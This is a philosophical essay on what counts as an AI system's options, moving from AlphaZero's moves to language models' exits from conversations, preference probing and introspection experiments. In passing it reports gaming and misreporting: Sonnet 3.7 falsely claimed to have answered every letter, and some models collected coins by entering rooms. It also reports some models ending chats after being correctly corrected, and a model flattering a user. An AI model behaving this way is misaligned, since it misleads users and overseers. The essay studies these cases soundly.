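Schwarz admits that he hasn't said what counts as a possible variation in someone's attitudes. He asks, for example, whether wanting to touch the spider on the wall is a possible variation in the desires of a person with a severe fear of spiders. The difficulty is worse for AlphaZero, because its evaluations come from millions of trained numbers, and changing them enough to make 1. a4 its top choice may amount to replacing it with a different program. If every network of the same shape counts as a variation, the test returns the list of legal moves, and the program's psychology makes no difference. If no other network counts, the only available decision is the one the program makes. The test is informative only if there is a principled position between these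 two, and Schwarz doesn't supply one.

Random draws cause another problem, which Schwarz mentions in a footnote. If attitudes do not fully determine decisions, there may be no decision that certain attitudes would lead to. In training, the program samples its move with probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, so there is no particular move that it would make. One could repair the test by asking whether some variation would make a decision nearly certain. Under a suitable change in v, almost all of the 800 simulations would begin with 1. e4, so that move would pass.

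The test also counts lucky successes. A language model that believed the safe's code was 482913 would print those digits, so if that happens to be the right code, the model can open the safe in Schwarz's sense. He accepts a similar result for someone who has a blueberry and a poisonous berry but doesn't know which is which. An available decision would cause them to eat the blueberry. But Schwarz says the options an agent weighs up must not include information the agent lacks, so "eat the blueberry" is not one of them. Similarly, a chess program that hasn't found a forced win can play the move that starts it, but "play the winning move" isn't on its list.

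The software around a program also affects the result. PettingZoo, a library of games for training agents, uses AlphaZero's encoding and gives the agent the mask, but still lets it submit an illegal move. Doing so ends the game with a reward of −1 for that agent and 0 for the other player. An agent that wanted to end the game could decide to do this, so in PettingZoo an illegal entry passes Schwarz's test. But an agent that submits the entry for moving its rook onto its own pawn forfeits the game without moving the rook, and at White's first move all 4,652 illegal entries have this same effect.

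Training is another source of zeros. In 2018 Rosemarin asked on the forum of Leela Chess Zero, a similar program, whether its network got better at recognising legal moves, in a thread titled *Learning to favor legal moves*. Alexander Lyashuk replied that the developers trained the network to give illegal moves zero probability. If someone removed the mask, which blocks illegal moves whatever the network learns, and connected a network like this to PettingZoo, illegal moves would be very rare, but a different evaluation could still produce one.

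### Keystrokes, moves and plans

As the 4,652 ways of forfeiting show, we have to decide how finely to describe actions before we can count options. AlphaZero's grid treats a square and a direction together as one action. Suppose the program instead had to type its move, such as "e2e4" to push the king's pawn two squares. With eight letters and eight digits, there are 16^4 = 65,536 strings of four characters, of which 20 are legal first moves. But the first keystroke has only eight legal values, the letters a to h. After "e" the program must type "2" and then "e" again, and only the last keystroke offers another choice, between "3" and "4". So White's first decision has eight or twenty options, depending on whether we count keystrokes or moves.

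Schwarz's test gives some guidance on how finely to divide an agent's behavior into decisions, which depends on where the agent's evaluations make a difference. If the program evaluates whole moves and then types the one it rates highest, no change in its evaluations would make it type "e2" and stop, so its decisions are between whole moves. If it scores each keystroke separately, each keystroke is its own decision.

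For people, this can make the options very fine-grained. Schwarz takes an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which an experienced marksman aims at a distant target and adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle. His control is so fine that he in effect chooses among thousands of combinations of forces in his joints. Schwarz argues that the marksman does more than choose to aim and leave the details to some process below the level of choice, because his goals and information explain why he points the rifle in one direction rather than another. On this view, Cover requires thousands of options.

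But it is hard to say what those options are. "Shoot at the target" is too coarse to tell them apart. An exact description of the forces is too fine, as Schwarz shows by imagining a prize for deciding on one particular combination. If that decision were on the marksman's list under that description, decision theory would call him irrational for failing to win the prize, although he has no idea which of his postures would win it. Schwarz's own solution is to give each possible decision a bare label, like the label for a motor command in a robot's software. The agent learns from experience what tends to happen after it chooses each label. (Jeffrey's solution was to treat options as sets of probabilities, which resembles the distribution view.)

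AlphaZero's encoded moves are much like these labels. The output for "from g1, two squares up and one to the left" is only a position in a grid until the program applies the rules to work out the resulting board. Chess is an unusually easy case because the effect of a legal move is certain. A robot on a slippery floor, by contrast, may send the command to move left and stay where it is.

Actions can also be larger than moves. McCarthy remarked that the things people say they can do, such as go to Australia or get a new house, are usually not single elementary actions. He also pointed out that human chess players consider the set of legal moves as a whole. For example, they call a position "cramped" when it offers few moves that aren't disastrous, and they try to put their opponent in such a position. In several of its games against the program Stockfish, AlphaZero gave up pieces for a long-term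 advantage, which looks like a plan. However, it outputs one move at a time and searches again on its next turn, so no single decision commits it to the whole attack, which also depends on the opponent's replies. The attack is something AlphaZero can do by McCarthy's standard, since some sequence of its outputs would achieve it, but by Schwarz's standard only the next step is clearly something it can do.

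A language model's list of tokens is more like a list of keystrokes than a list of chess moves. The rules of chess determine when a turn is complete, so everyone agrees that "e2" is only half of one. No such rule divides a message in a conversation into complete actions, and the word "I" can begin a refusal, a joke or a recipe. Even a complete answer can be a different action in a different conversation. As Schwarz observes, someone may be disposed to say "yes" to a piece of cake and "no" to a saucer of mud, so "saying yes" is a poor description of what the person chooses.

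The list of tokens also fails Cover. Suppose the assistant in the reference case can decline the manager's request. No single token would guarantee that it declines, because after any first token, later draws might still produce a glowing letter. The exception is a model whose first token nearly determines the rest, as "Sure" may do in some aligned models.

This partly solves the earlier problem of how to group long texts into options. One could group them by the differences that the system's evaluations could bring about. Whether the assistant mentions the worker's carelessness may well depend on how it weighs honesty against helpfulness, while where it puts a comma probably doesn't. So it is plausible to treat refusal and compliance as separate options, but not refusals that differ only in punctuation. This method is harder to apply to a language model than to AlphaZero, which has a separate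 number v that researchers can inspect.

### Options as a basic kind of possibility

John Maier doubts that any test of this sort can define an option. He takes options to be a basic kind of possibility that people already understand from making choices. In their review of his book, *‘Options and Agency’ by John T. Maier*, Kikkert and Vetter (2024) explain that only two principles govern options on his account. The Possibility Principle is that if an act is an option for an agent, it is possible that the agent does it. The Performance Principle is his claim, already mentioned, that whatever an agent does was one of its options.

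Under these principles, the move AlphaZero played was an option, and a move that the mask blocked was not, at least if we hold the mask fixed. The principles don't determine whether the seventeen unvisited legal moves were options, which is the disputed question.

Maier can still appeal to the appearance of deliberation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will* (2023), he argues that AlphaZero, like a human chess player, appears to have a variety of moves available, consider them and pick one. He regards this as fallible evidence that it really faces options, the same kind of evidence that we have for dolphins. He doesn't think it is enough that a system can be conveniently modeled as a chooser, since we could model a marionette that way although it chooses nothing. This argument better supports counting searched moves as options than unsearched ones, because a legal move that gets no visits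 plays little part in anything that resembles deliberation.

He also contrasts AlphaZero, which may respond differently to the same opening, with a calculator, which is not free to give different answers to 4 + 4. This is weaker evidence because the difference is clearest when AlphaZero samples its moves, as in training. A calculator with a random fault would also give different answers, without gaining any options.

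Kikkert and Vetter find a tension in Maier's theory. Maier holds that options are coarser than the world. For example, a person like Boylan's poor darts player may have the option of hitting the board but not of hitting any particular point on it. But when the dart lands, the person has hit a particular point, and by the Performance Principle, hitting that point was an option, even though it seemed not to be one before the throw.

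AlphaZero mostly avoids this problem in a match, because its evaluations determine the exact move. The problem returns in training, where AlphaZero samples its moves. If 1. e4 has a probability of 0.05 and AlphaZero samples it, the move counts as an option under the Performance Principle, even though the search determined only its probability.

### Whether the program chooses at all

List would not count a chess computer as a chooser. He grants that one can describe it as considering every permitted move and choosing the best according to its goal. But one can also describe it as a machine whose states are positions on the board, with a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. The second description includes no choices or alternatives and, List argues, explains the machine's behaviour equally well. He thinks we should attribute free will only where treating a system as a choosing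 agent gives a clearly better explanation. A thermostat also fails this standard, although one could say it "chooses" to turn on the heating because it "believes" the room is cold.

McCarthy thought that a typical chess program of his time had a little free will, because it listed the available moves, scored them and chose the highest-scoring one. He thought a car had none. In a later essay, *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002), he held that a deterministic mechanism can make a genuine choice among alternatives.

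List notes a possible reply in a footnote, which is that we haven't eliminated the choice if we need the program's goal to state the rule that takes each position to the next. This seems right for AlphaZero. Nobody could write out the next position for every position in chess, and in practice we find the rule's output by running the network and the search, which compare moves by how well they are likely to turn out. List also allows that a system may count as a chooser if its complexity makes other explanations infeasible in practice.

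A defender of List's verdict could say that the code supplies a third explanation, a short one that mentions no choices: the program multiplies numbers, counts visits and outputs the most visited move. This explains how the program produces a move, but it is less helpful for explaining why it made one move rather than another, and List himself holds that good explanations often take this contrastive form. Silver and colleagues followed AlphaZero's search through a million simulations after Black's 29th move in a game against Stockfish. The search examined one pawn push, 30. c6, but AlphaZero eventually played another, 30. d5. Someone who asks why it didn't play 30. c6 wants to know what was worse about the positions after that move. To answer, we have to treat 30. c6 as an alternative, even though only the most visited move could be played in a match.

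## A model that may end the conversation

The rules of chess determine which moves AlphaZero can make, but companies that run chatbots have to decide some of the options their models have. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, the ability to end a conversation. Before then, a Claude model could refuse a request or change the subject, but it had to answer every message, however long a user kept abusing it.

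Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes when Claude may end a conversation. The feature was available only in the consumer chat apps. Claude may use it when the user asks, or as a last resort once several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed and there seems to be no hope of a productive exchange. Anthropic instructs it not to end a conversation if users might be about to harm themselves or someone else. Afterward, the user can't add messages to that conversation, but can keep talking to Claude by starting a new one immediately or by editing an earlier message to create a new branch.

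Anthropic let Claude end conversations mainly out of concern for its possible welfare. The company said it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status and described the exit as a low-cost precaution in case it does. In tests before its release, Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks, showed what the company called apparent distress when users kept asking for them, and tended to end such conversations when simulations allowed it.

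In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos Preview. *Model Welfare*, part of an online summary of the card, reports that the model's interview answers favoured having a tool to end conversations, especially harmful ones. *Section 5*, from the same summary, lists the lack of such a tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, among the model's top concerns. By November, Claude could end extreme conversations in Claude Code too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*.

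Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) also announced new terms on abusive behaviour toward its models, in force since November 12. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) quotes a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior", with exemptions for ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that the ban is enforced mainly by the model ending the conversation. This makes an exit harder to interpret, because a model might now leave to enforce a company rule rather than because of any preference of its own.

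### How often models leave

In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) studied how often models leave a conversation when they can. They tested three ways to leave. The model could call a software tool, write a particular string of letters, or respond to a temporary message presented as a well-being check, using one emoji if it wanted to stay and another if it wanted a new conversation. None of these exits did anything, and the standard instructions told the models that using one would not affect the current conversation.

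Three open models, from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families, continued people's real conversations with ChatGPT and similar systems. Depending on the model and the method, they left at some point in 0.28% to 32% of the conversations. Ensign and colleagues think these figures are too high. The transcripts contained another model's answers, which for unknown reasons could raise the rate of leaving as much as fourfold. Also, 22% of one Qwen model's apparent exits after the well-being check were mistakes. For example, if a user had been asking for translations, the model might translate the question about leaving instead of answering it. After correcting for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimate a range of 0.06% to 7%.

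They also wrote 1,630 single requests based on the kinds of conversation that models had left, and tried them on many more models. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. Most of these requests were for something harmful, though one was about finding a six-month-old tuna sandwich. Some models in the study also left when a user correctly pointed out a mistake.

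How often a model left depended heavily on how it was asked. One small model, Hermes 3 Llama 3.2 3B, left on 59.15% of a set of neutral prompts when the well-being check mentioned leaving first, and on 10.8% when it mentioned staying first. This model was an outlier that left almost every kind of conversation, but the order affected other models too, and not always in the same direction. Changing "switch to a new interaction" to "end this chat" raised the exit rate for some models and methods. Wording mostly affected how often a model left and had less effect on which kinds of request it left. Changing the method, such as from the tool to the well-being check, also changed which requests led to an exit.

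A model that can refuse a request already has a way out of the task, but Ensign and colleagues found some evidence that an exit still adds something. They estimate that in up to 13% of the real conversations, a model left without having refused anything. Prompts designed to break down a model's refusals tended to make it leave more often. For the tool and the string, the figures for leaving without refusing are only approximate, because the researchers measured refusals and exits in separate runs and multiplied the probabilities. If a model refuses a request half the time and leaves half the time, this method gives 25% for leaving without refusing, but the true figure could be anything from zero to 50%.

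### Stated preferences and behaviour

A rate of leaving would be easier to interpret if we had separate evidence of what a model prefers. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, looked for such evidence in three Claude models. They asked each model what it would like to talk about, sampling 100 answers to each of three wordings, and noted the most common topics. Then they placed the model in a simulated building with four rooms. One room held letters about the model's favourite topics, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and hostile criticism. The model first toured every room and saw samples of what each held. After that it could move around, read letters or wait.

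Each model had ten sessions with no costs or rewards. In ten more, after the first four letters, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the room of criticism cost 2, and the model had 200 coins to spend. In the final ten, entering the favourite room earned 2 coins and entering the room of criticism earned 20.

Without coins, Opus 4 took 42% of its letters from its favourite room and Sonnet 4 took 55%, compared with the 25% expected if the topic made no difference. The older Sonnet 3.7 took 26%. When the favourite room was expensive, Opus 4's share fell to 36% and Sonnet 4's to 28%. When that room paid least, Opus 4's share was 33% and Sonnet 4's was 25%. When criticism paid best, Sonnet 3.7 read an average of 5.8 letters of criticism per session and 2.3 on its favourite topics.

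Tagliabue and Dung conclude that the stated preferences of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 matched their behaviour, and that Sonnet 3.7's did not. The sessions without coins are good evidence for this. The sessions with costs are weaker evidence, because the coins had no other use, 200 coins bought ten visits to the favourite room, and after paying once a model could stay and read as much as it liked. The rewards were also for entering a room rather than for reading, and some models went in and out of the room of criticism just to collect coins.

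Some of the behaviour came from mistakes about which options were open. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty. In over 95% of test runs, Sonnet 3.7 stopped exploring after five to seven minutes and reported that it had answered every letter, though many of the 80 remained unread. When the researchers told it how many letters there were, it explored more but treated 80 as a target. Someone who looked only at which letters it read could have mistaken its false belief that none were left for a lack of interest.

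The models' answers about their own welfare were much less stable. In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung used a 42-item questionnaire on topics such as autonomy and purpose in life, with total scores from 42 to 294. Opus 4's average rose from 178 to 204 when it had to put its answer in a code block. So a stated preference can support the evidence from behaviour, but relying on a single answer would be risky.

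### Four versions of the exit

Suppose a user has been insulting a model for an hour. The exit is a short command that ends the conversation if the model writes it and the surrounding software recognises it. There are four versions of the case:

- The open exit works, and the model knows about it. The model writes the command with a probability of 0.2.
- The secret exit works, but nobody has told the model. The command is eight tokens long and each has a probability of one in a hundred, so the model would write it by accident with a probability of 10^−16.
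- The dummy exit is one that the model believes in, but someone has disconnected it. The model writes the command with a probability of 0.2 and the conversation goes on.
- The disused exit works, and the model knows about it, but training has reduced the probability of the command to one in a billion.

| Exit | Support view | Action-space view | Endorsement view | Distribution view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
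| Open | An option | An option | An option if the model would stand by leaving | The model can choose how likely it is to leave |
| Secret | An option, but only by luck | An option | An option only if reflection can add missing facts | The model can't knowingly choose a chance of leaving |
| Dummy | The command is an option, but leaving is not | Same as the support view | Endorsed only while the model is misinformed | The model can choose only how likely it is to send the command |
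| Disused | An option unless truncation removes it | An option | Depends on what the model would stand by after training | An option if the model could have chosen other probabilities |

With softmax alone, the command has a positive probability in all four cases, so if options are texts, the support view does not distinguish the open exit from the dummy. If options are outcomes, the dummy is no longer an option but the secret exit still is, just as opening the safe was an option for a model that could only guess the code. Top-p sampling would probably remove the command in both the secret and the disused case, even though the model in the first lacks a piece of information, while the model in the second knows about the exit and may have no inclination to use it.

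The action-space view handles the disused exit well, since training doesn't change what the interface allows, but it has trouble with the secret exit. If someone is in a room with an unlocked door and has every reason to think it is locked, they can leave in one sense, but it would be misleading to tell them that they had been free to go all along.

On the endorsement view, we have to decide what the model would know when it reflects. If it could learn new facts, it might endorse using the secret exit and would see no point in using the dummy. If it could not, it might endorse using the dummy but not the secret exit. The disused exit raises a different problem, because the training that made leaving so improbable may also have changed what the model would endorse.

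The distribution view has a similar difficulty with the exit that the model almost never uses. Staying was the model's own choice if it chose a one-in-a-billion probability of leaving when it could have chosen 0.2, but it had no choice if training left it only one possible set of probabilities. We can't tell which is true from the probability alone.

### Do options depend on beliefs?

Schwarz describes an agent that believes its options are A and B, when they are really A and C. Both B and C are better than A. Decision theory shouldn't recommend C, because the agent doesn't know about it, or B, because it is impossible. A model with both the dummy and the secret exit has this problem. A is staying, B is leaving by the disconnected command, and C is leaving by the command nobody has mentioned.

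Here the Ability condition from the chess case conflicts with another reasonable requirement, that an agent's options should depend only on its perspective. Otherwise an agent could count as irrational for missing something it had no way of knowing.

The philosopher Brian Hedden tried to satisfy both by treating options as decisions rather than outward actions. The model with the dummy can't leave, but perhaps it can decide to leave. As Schwarz reports, Hedden argued that the decisions an agent can make don't depend on outside facts it may not know. As an illustration, he considered the view that an agent can decide to do something as long as it doesn't believe it would fail to do it after deciding. On that view, the model with the dummy can decide to leave, but a model that is sure it has no exit can't.

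Justis Koon argues, on the contrary, that options must be external, meaning they depend partly on facts outside the agent's mind. One of Schwarz's examples shows the appeal of this position. A demon watches your brain and will strike you down as soon as it detects that you are about to decide to turn left. You can't decide to turn left, even though you know nothing about the demon. A company could build something similar by monitoring a network's internal signals and switching to a standard reply whenever the network was about to decide to end the conversation. Two models could then have the same beliefs even though only the unmonitored one could decide to leave.

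Hedden accepts that the demon's victim lacks the ability, but holds that decision theory doesn't apply to such cases. Schwarz is inclined to set them aside too, although he thinks their mere possibility refutes Hedden's claim that an agent's available decisions never depend on outside facts the agent doesn't know.

Schwarz's bare labels for decisions, discussed earlier with the marksman example, avoid part of the conflict because a model could choose the label for the exit command while giving some probability to the command having no effect.

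This also lets the model learn that an exit is a dummy. Suppose it starts out 90% confident that the exit is connected, and thinks that a connected exit works 99 times in 100. After one failed attempt, its confidence should be

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.08

After a second failure it should be below 0.1%. One of the Qwen models that Ensign and colleagues tested was much slower to give up. Its instructions explained that the tool wouldn't affect the conversation, but it sometimes called the tool repeatedly. In one case it made 13 calls before reporting that its attempts had failed and writing the story the user wanted.

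The best answer probably depends on the purpose of the assessment. To judge whether a model acts rationally, we need to consider the options as they appear from its perspective. A model acts reasonably if it tries a dummy exit it has good reason to trust, and it makes no mistake if it stays because nobody mentioned the secret exit. The thirteenth attempt at the dummy exit is harder to defend, but that criticism also relies on what the model had already observed.

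Assessing welfare requires the external facts. A dummy exit would not give the model any freedom to leave, however firmly the model believed in it. The belief might be reassuring, but that would be a different benefit. External facts may not be enough for a capability in Sen's sense, however, because an exit that someone has no reason to try does little for them. I would therefore count the open exit fully, the dummy not at all, and the secret exit as an opportunity that the company could make real with one sentence of instructions.

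The option to end the conversation is hardest to assess when the model doesn't use it, because its value depends on whether the model could use it if it had a reason to.

### Why a low rate of use proves little

Suppose a model never leaves in 10,000 conversations. If the true rate were 0.03%, a record with no exits would have a probability of only about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower. But we can't infer from this record why it is low. If the exit were missing, the probability of seeing no exits would be 1. If the exit worked and the model used it once in a billion conversations, the probability would be 0.99999. The record therefore gives us almost no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

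A low average rate of leaving can also hide frequent use of the exit in the conversations that matter. If one conversation in 10,000 is seriously abusive, and the model leaves 80% of those and no others, its overall rate is 0.008%. A model that leaves at random, whatever the user says, could have the same rate.

A low exit rate may also reflect a model's instructions. Claude is supposed to leave only as a last resort, so if it follows its instructions, it will rarely leave even if it would otherwise do so often. Ensign and colleagues warn that the last-resort condition may exclude some important cases. They also note that training a model to be helpful may suppress the reports of distress that would otherwise lead to an exit. Changing the order of two sentences changed the Hermes model's exit rate more than fivefold, though its options stayed the same.

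Asking the model to leave, which Anthropic's conditions allow a user to do, is more informative. The conversation should end if the exit is open, but continue after the command appears if the exit is a dummy. A model with a secret exit won't produce the right command until someone tells it what to write. If a model with a disused exit leaves on request, the option has survived training. If it can't, training may have removed an ability as well as an inclination. This happened to many of the models that Dierking and colleagues trained to favour one side of a dilemma.

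If a model leaves when asked, that shows the exit is available, but not whether the model would prefer to use it. To test its preference, one could make the conversations gradually more abusive, or attach penalties and rewards to leaving, and compare the results with the model's stated preferences, as Tagliabue and Dung did with their rooms. If a model consistently said it preferred to leave and could leave on request, but still stayed through severe abuse, there would be some reason to suspect that its instructions or training were keeping it from acting on that preference.

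Outsiders have little of this evidence for Claude. Goa found no published figures on how often it ends conversations. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter tried to provoke an exit, but the model kept chatting. The attempt may not have met the conditions, or the model may have had some chance of leaving and happened to stay. In April 2026 the chat apps had an exit and Claude Code did not. Most people who used both would have seen no difference, since Anthropic expected the vast majority of users never to notice the feature.

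## A reply the model rejects on reflection

A user who has just finished a first novel shows a language model a dull chapter and asks what it thinks. Suppose the model has a 0.5 probability of calling the chapter brilliant, 0.4 of mixing praise with criticism, and 0.1 of bluntly advising the user to start again. The sampled reply calls it brilliant. When the user later asks the model to review its answer, it replies that the chapter isn't brilliant and that it shouldn't have said it was.

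On the endorsement view, the assistant in the reference-letter case had only two options. The view also implies that flattery was never an option for this model, even though it was the most likely reply. To apply the view, we have to find out what a model would endorse. The obvious method is to ask the model whether it meant what it said, and researchers have tried something similar with single words.

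### Asking a model whether it meant a word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked what word it brought to mind. He then put a randomly chosen word, such as "bread", into the transcript as if the model had answered with it (a prefill), and asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. He tested 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and another Claude model judged the answers. The models typically said, correctly, that the word was an accident.

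A model could work this out in two ways. It could reread the sentence and consider what it would have said, or it could consult what it had computed before the word appeared, including its prediction of its own answer. To find out which it does, Lindsey planted the concept of the inserted word, "bread", in the model's internal activity. He recorded the activity when the model was about to discuss bread and subtracted the average activity for 100 other words. He then added the difference to the model's activity while it was reading the sentence, before it reached the inserted word.

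Models disowned the word less often when the matching concept had been planted. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and in Opus 4.1 it was strongest slightly over halfway through its layers. Lindsey also planted an unrelated concept, to check that the disturbance alone wasn't responsible. Planting the right concept later, while the model was reading the question about whether it meant the word, did not have a similar effect. So these models seem to check the word against a record of what they were about to say.

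When a model accepted the word, it also made up a reason for having thought of it. In one example, the model said it had meant to write "bread", then called its own explanation bizarre and withdrew it. Lindsey counted this reply as accepting the word. He stresses that the abilities in his experiments are unreliable, and he used only one or a few wordings for each test.

The simplest mechanism Lindsey suggests is a check on how likely the word was, given the model's earlier activity. But a system that samples sometimes produces unlikely words without anyone inserting them. If a model's policy gives "bread" a probability of one in a thousand and the model samples it, the word is the model's own output but might fail the same check. Lindsey didn't test rare words that the models had sampled themselves, so we don't know whether they would disown them. The flattering reply, with a probability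 of 0.5, would presumably pass even though the model rejects it on reflection, because the check measures how expected an output was, not whether the model approves of it.

### Recognition and rejection come apart

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on this point in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They collected harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. Then they inserted text arguing for the opposite answer and let the model continue. They recorded whether it went back to its usual preference, and afterwards asked it whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else. The model had to answer "me" or "not me".

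Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they were placed, and never disowned unaltered text. With more elaborate prompting, it recognised 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. But whether it recognised an insertion often didn't match whether it abandoned the inserted view.

| Where the opposing text was | Answered "not me" but kept to the inserted view | Answered "me" but returned to its own preference |
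|---|---|---|
| Opening of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Reasoning before the answer | 11% | 25% |
| An earlier turn of the conversation | 4% | 28% |

The two columns add up to between 32% and 40% of trials, but they would be close to zero if disowning a reply were the same as rejecting it. Disowning and rejecting also depended on different cues. Claude models were much more likely to say "not me" when another model had rephrased the inserted reasoning, but the rephrasing had little consistent effect on whether they went back to their own preference. That depended mostly on whether the inserted text opposed that preference.

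A model that returns to its usual preference after a different answer is inserted comes closer to rejecting that answer on reflection than a model that says "not me". But it may return because its usual answer is still the most probable continuation, without having assessed the inserted one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell these explanations apart without looking inside the models.

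Answers about authorship also had odd causes. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 said "not me" about nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident also changed the results. Someone who took "not me" to mean "I don't stand by this" would conclude that Opus 4.6 rejected nearly everything it had done.

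G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a test similar to the one with "bread" on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They asked it, for example, to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and then to say whether someone else had written the opening of its answer. When they inserted the opening "Haggis is", the model usually answered that someone else had written it. They then replaced the model's stored computations for the user's question with ones from a question that asked for haggis, which made it accept the insertion as its own. When the model had chosen a food freely, with nothing inserted, the same replacement could make it disown its own answer, and this happened in all eight subject areas they tried.

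The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer and was about to give its verdict. So Llama appears to check its authorship only when someone asks. If the same is true of endorsement, which nobody has shown, the model may have no verdict on a reply until someone asks for one.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tried to replicate a related experiment of Lindsey's, in which a model has to detect and name a planted concept. Two large open models often detected that something was unusual but were poor at identifying it. About three quarters of one model's wrong guesses were "apple". They didn't repeat the test with disowned words, but their result is a reason to be wary of the explanations models give in that test. A model might correctly detect a mismatch, or the lack of one, and make up the rest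 of its explanation.

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an online essay, raises a more basic doubt. Language models learn mostly by predicting other people's text, so they have little reason to treat "I" in a transcript as referring to themselves. The essay compares a model writing an assistant's lines to one writing lines for Spider-Man. The model can write Spider-Man acting bravely and saying that he values bravery, using the same description of the character for both. An assistant's statement that it rejects flattery could arise the same way.

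The findings of G. and Lindsey count somewhat against this picture. Models that had been through assistant training were less uncertain about the next word when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's, and the base version of Llama showed no such difference. The effect was strongest for the default assistant character. Training therefore seems to give a model some special relationship to the assistant's words. But a model can tell its own words from another's without approving of them, just as people can recognise their own handwriting in old diaries that embarrass them.

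### Why count only endorsed replies?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of what it means to stand by a desire in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He described an unwilling addict who wants a drug but also wants to abstain, and who wants the desire to abstain to be the one they act on. Frankfurt called this last kind of want a second-order volition. If the addict takes the drug anyway, the craving is in one sense their own, but Frankfurt thought they could meaningfully say that a force other than their own had moved them.

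The model that flatters the novelist looks a bit like this addict. Perhaps its training rewarded replies that pleased users, so it tends to give praise, but when it reviews the reply it rejects the flattery in favour of honesty. A defender of the endorsement view can argue that an option has to be something the agent could accept as its own act. On this argument, flattery happens to the model, as drug-taking happens to the addict.

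Frankfurt's account doesn't establish this by itself, because it concerns which actions are fully an agent's own rather than which are available. He also described a willing addict, who is glad to have the craving but would take the drug even if they weren't. Frankfurt held that this person takes it of their own free will despite having no alternative. So in his theory, endorsement can make an action the agent's own even when the agent has no other option.

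The endorsement view also has an awkward result for agents with no attitude to their own desires, whom Frankfurt called wantons. AlphaZero evaluates moves but not its goal of winning. If only endorsed actions are options, AlphaZero has no options, even at the start of a chess game, when twenty moves are legal.

Economists reached a related idea while trying to measure freedom. In 1990 Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that any ranking of sets by the freedom they offer must go by the number of alternatives in each set if it meets three simple conditions. The conditions are that all sets with one member offer equal freedom, that two alternatives offer more than one, and that adding the same new alternative to two sets doesn't change which offers more. By this measure, our model gains freedom whenever it has one more reply to choose from, even if that reply is insulting or garbled.

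Sen objected that a choice among three alternatives that a person considers bad, awful and gruesome offers less freedom than a choice among three that the person considers good. Adding only dreadful alternatives adds little or no freedom. This seems right, and the endorsement view explains it, since an agent would not endorse the dreadful ones.

In *Evaluating Choice* (1982), the political philosopher Peter Jones and the economist Robert Sugden had already proposed that a new alternative adds significant choice only if a reasonable person might choose it. Pattanaik and Xu developed this in *On Preference and Freedom* (1998). Let P be the collection of all the preference rankings that a reasonable person might have. An alternative x in a set S then counts only if some ranking in P puts it at the top of the set, alone or tied:

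C(S) = {x in S : some ranking in P places x at least as high as everything else in S}

The amount of freedom is the number of members of C(S). Suppose some reasonable people would give the novelist the mixed review, others would give the blunt verdict, and no reasonable person would choose the flattery. Then C(S) has two members, and adding any number of insults to S doesn't change that.

However, the count can fall when a set gets better. Suppose the model learns to give a mixed review along with a rewritten first page, and every reasonable person would prefer this to any other reply. It is now the only reply at the top of any ranking in P, so C(S) shrinks from two members to one. The formula may still measure something useful about freedom, such as the room for reasonable disagreement. But it would be strange to say that the blunt verdict stopped being an option because the model learned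 to give a better reply.

The formula also differs from the endorsement view because it depends on what any reasonable person might choose, not on what this particular system would stand by. A reply that this model would never endorse can therefore still count if someone else could sensibly prefer it.

### Becoming freer by wanting less

This difference matters because of a problem Isaiah Berlin found in his own work. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he treated freedom roughly as the absence of people who stop you from doing what you want. He later realised that on this definition a person could become freer by ceasing to want whatever others deny them, so a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to be content. In the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), Berlin therefore made freedom depend on which doors are open, whether or not a person wants to go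 through them.

Training can stop a model from endorsing a reply it is prevented from giving, much as Berlin's tyrant conditions his subjects not to want what he denies them. Suppose that, on reflection, the model endorses three replies to the novelist: the mixed review, the blunt verdict and a polite refusal to judge other people's art. The operator's software intercepts the refusal and has the model sample another reply, so the model can give only two of the three. The company then trains the model until, on reflection, it no longer endorses refusing. The model can now give every reply it endorses, although the software still blocks the refusal.

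If we measured freedom by the share of endorsed replies that are available, the training would have raised it from two thirds to one. The endorsement view instead counts the available endorsed replies, so it gives two before and after the training and avoids Berlin's objection in its original form. But it has similar problems. If the company trained the model to approve of flattery, the model would gain an option even though its probabilities and interface stayed the same. And once the model has stopped endorsing the refusal, blocking that reply no longer takes away an option. A company could train a model to disapprove of ending conversations, remove the exit, and say that it had taken no option away.

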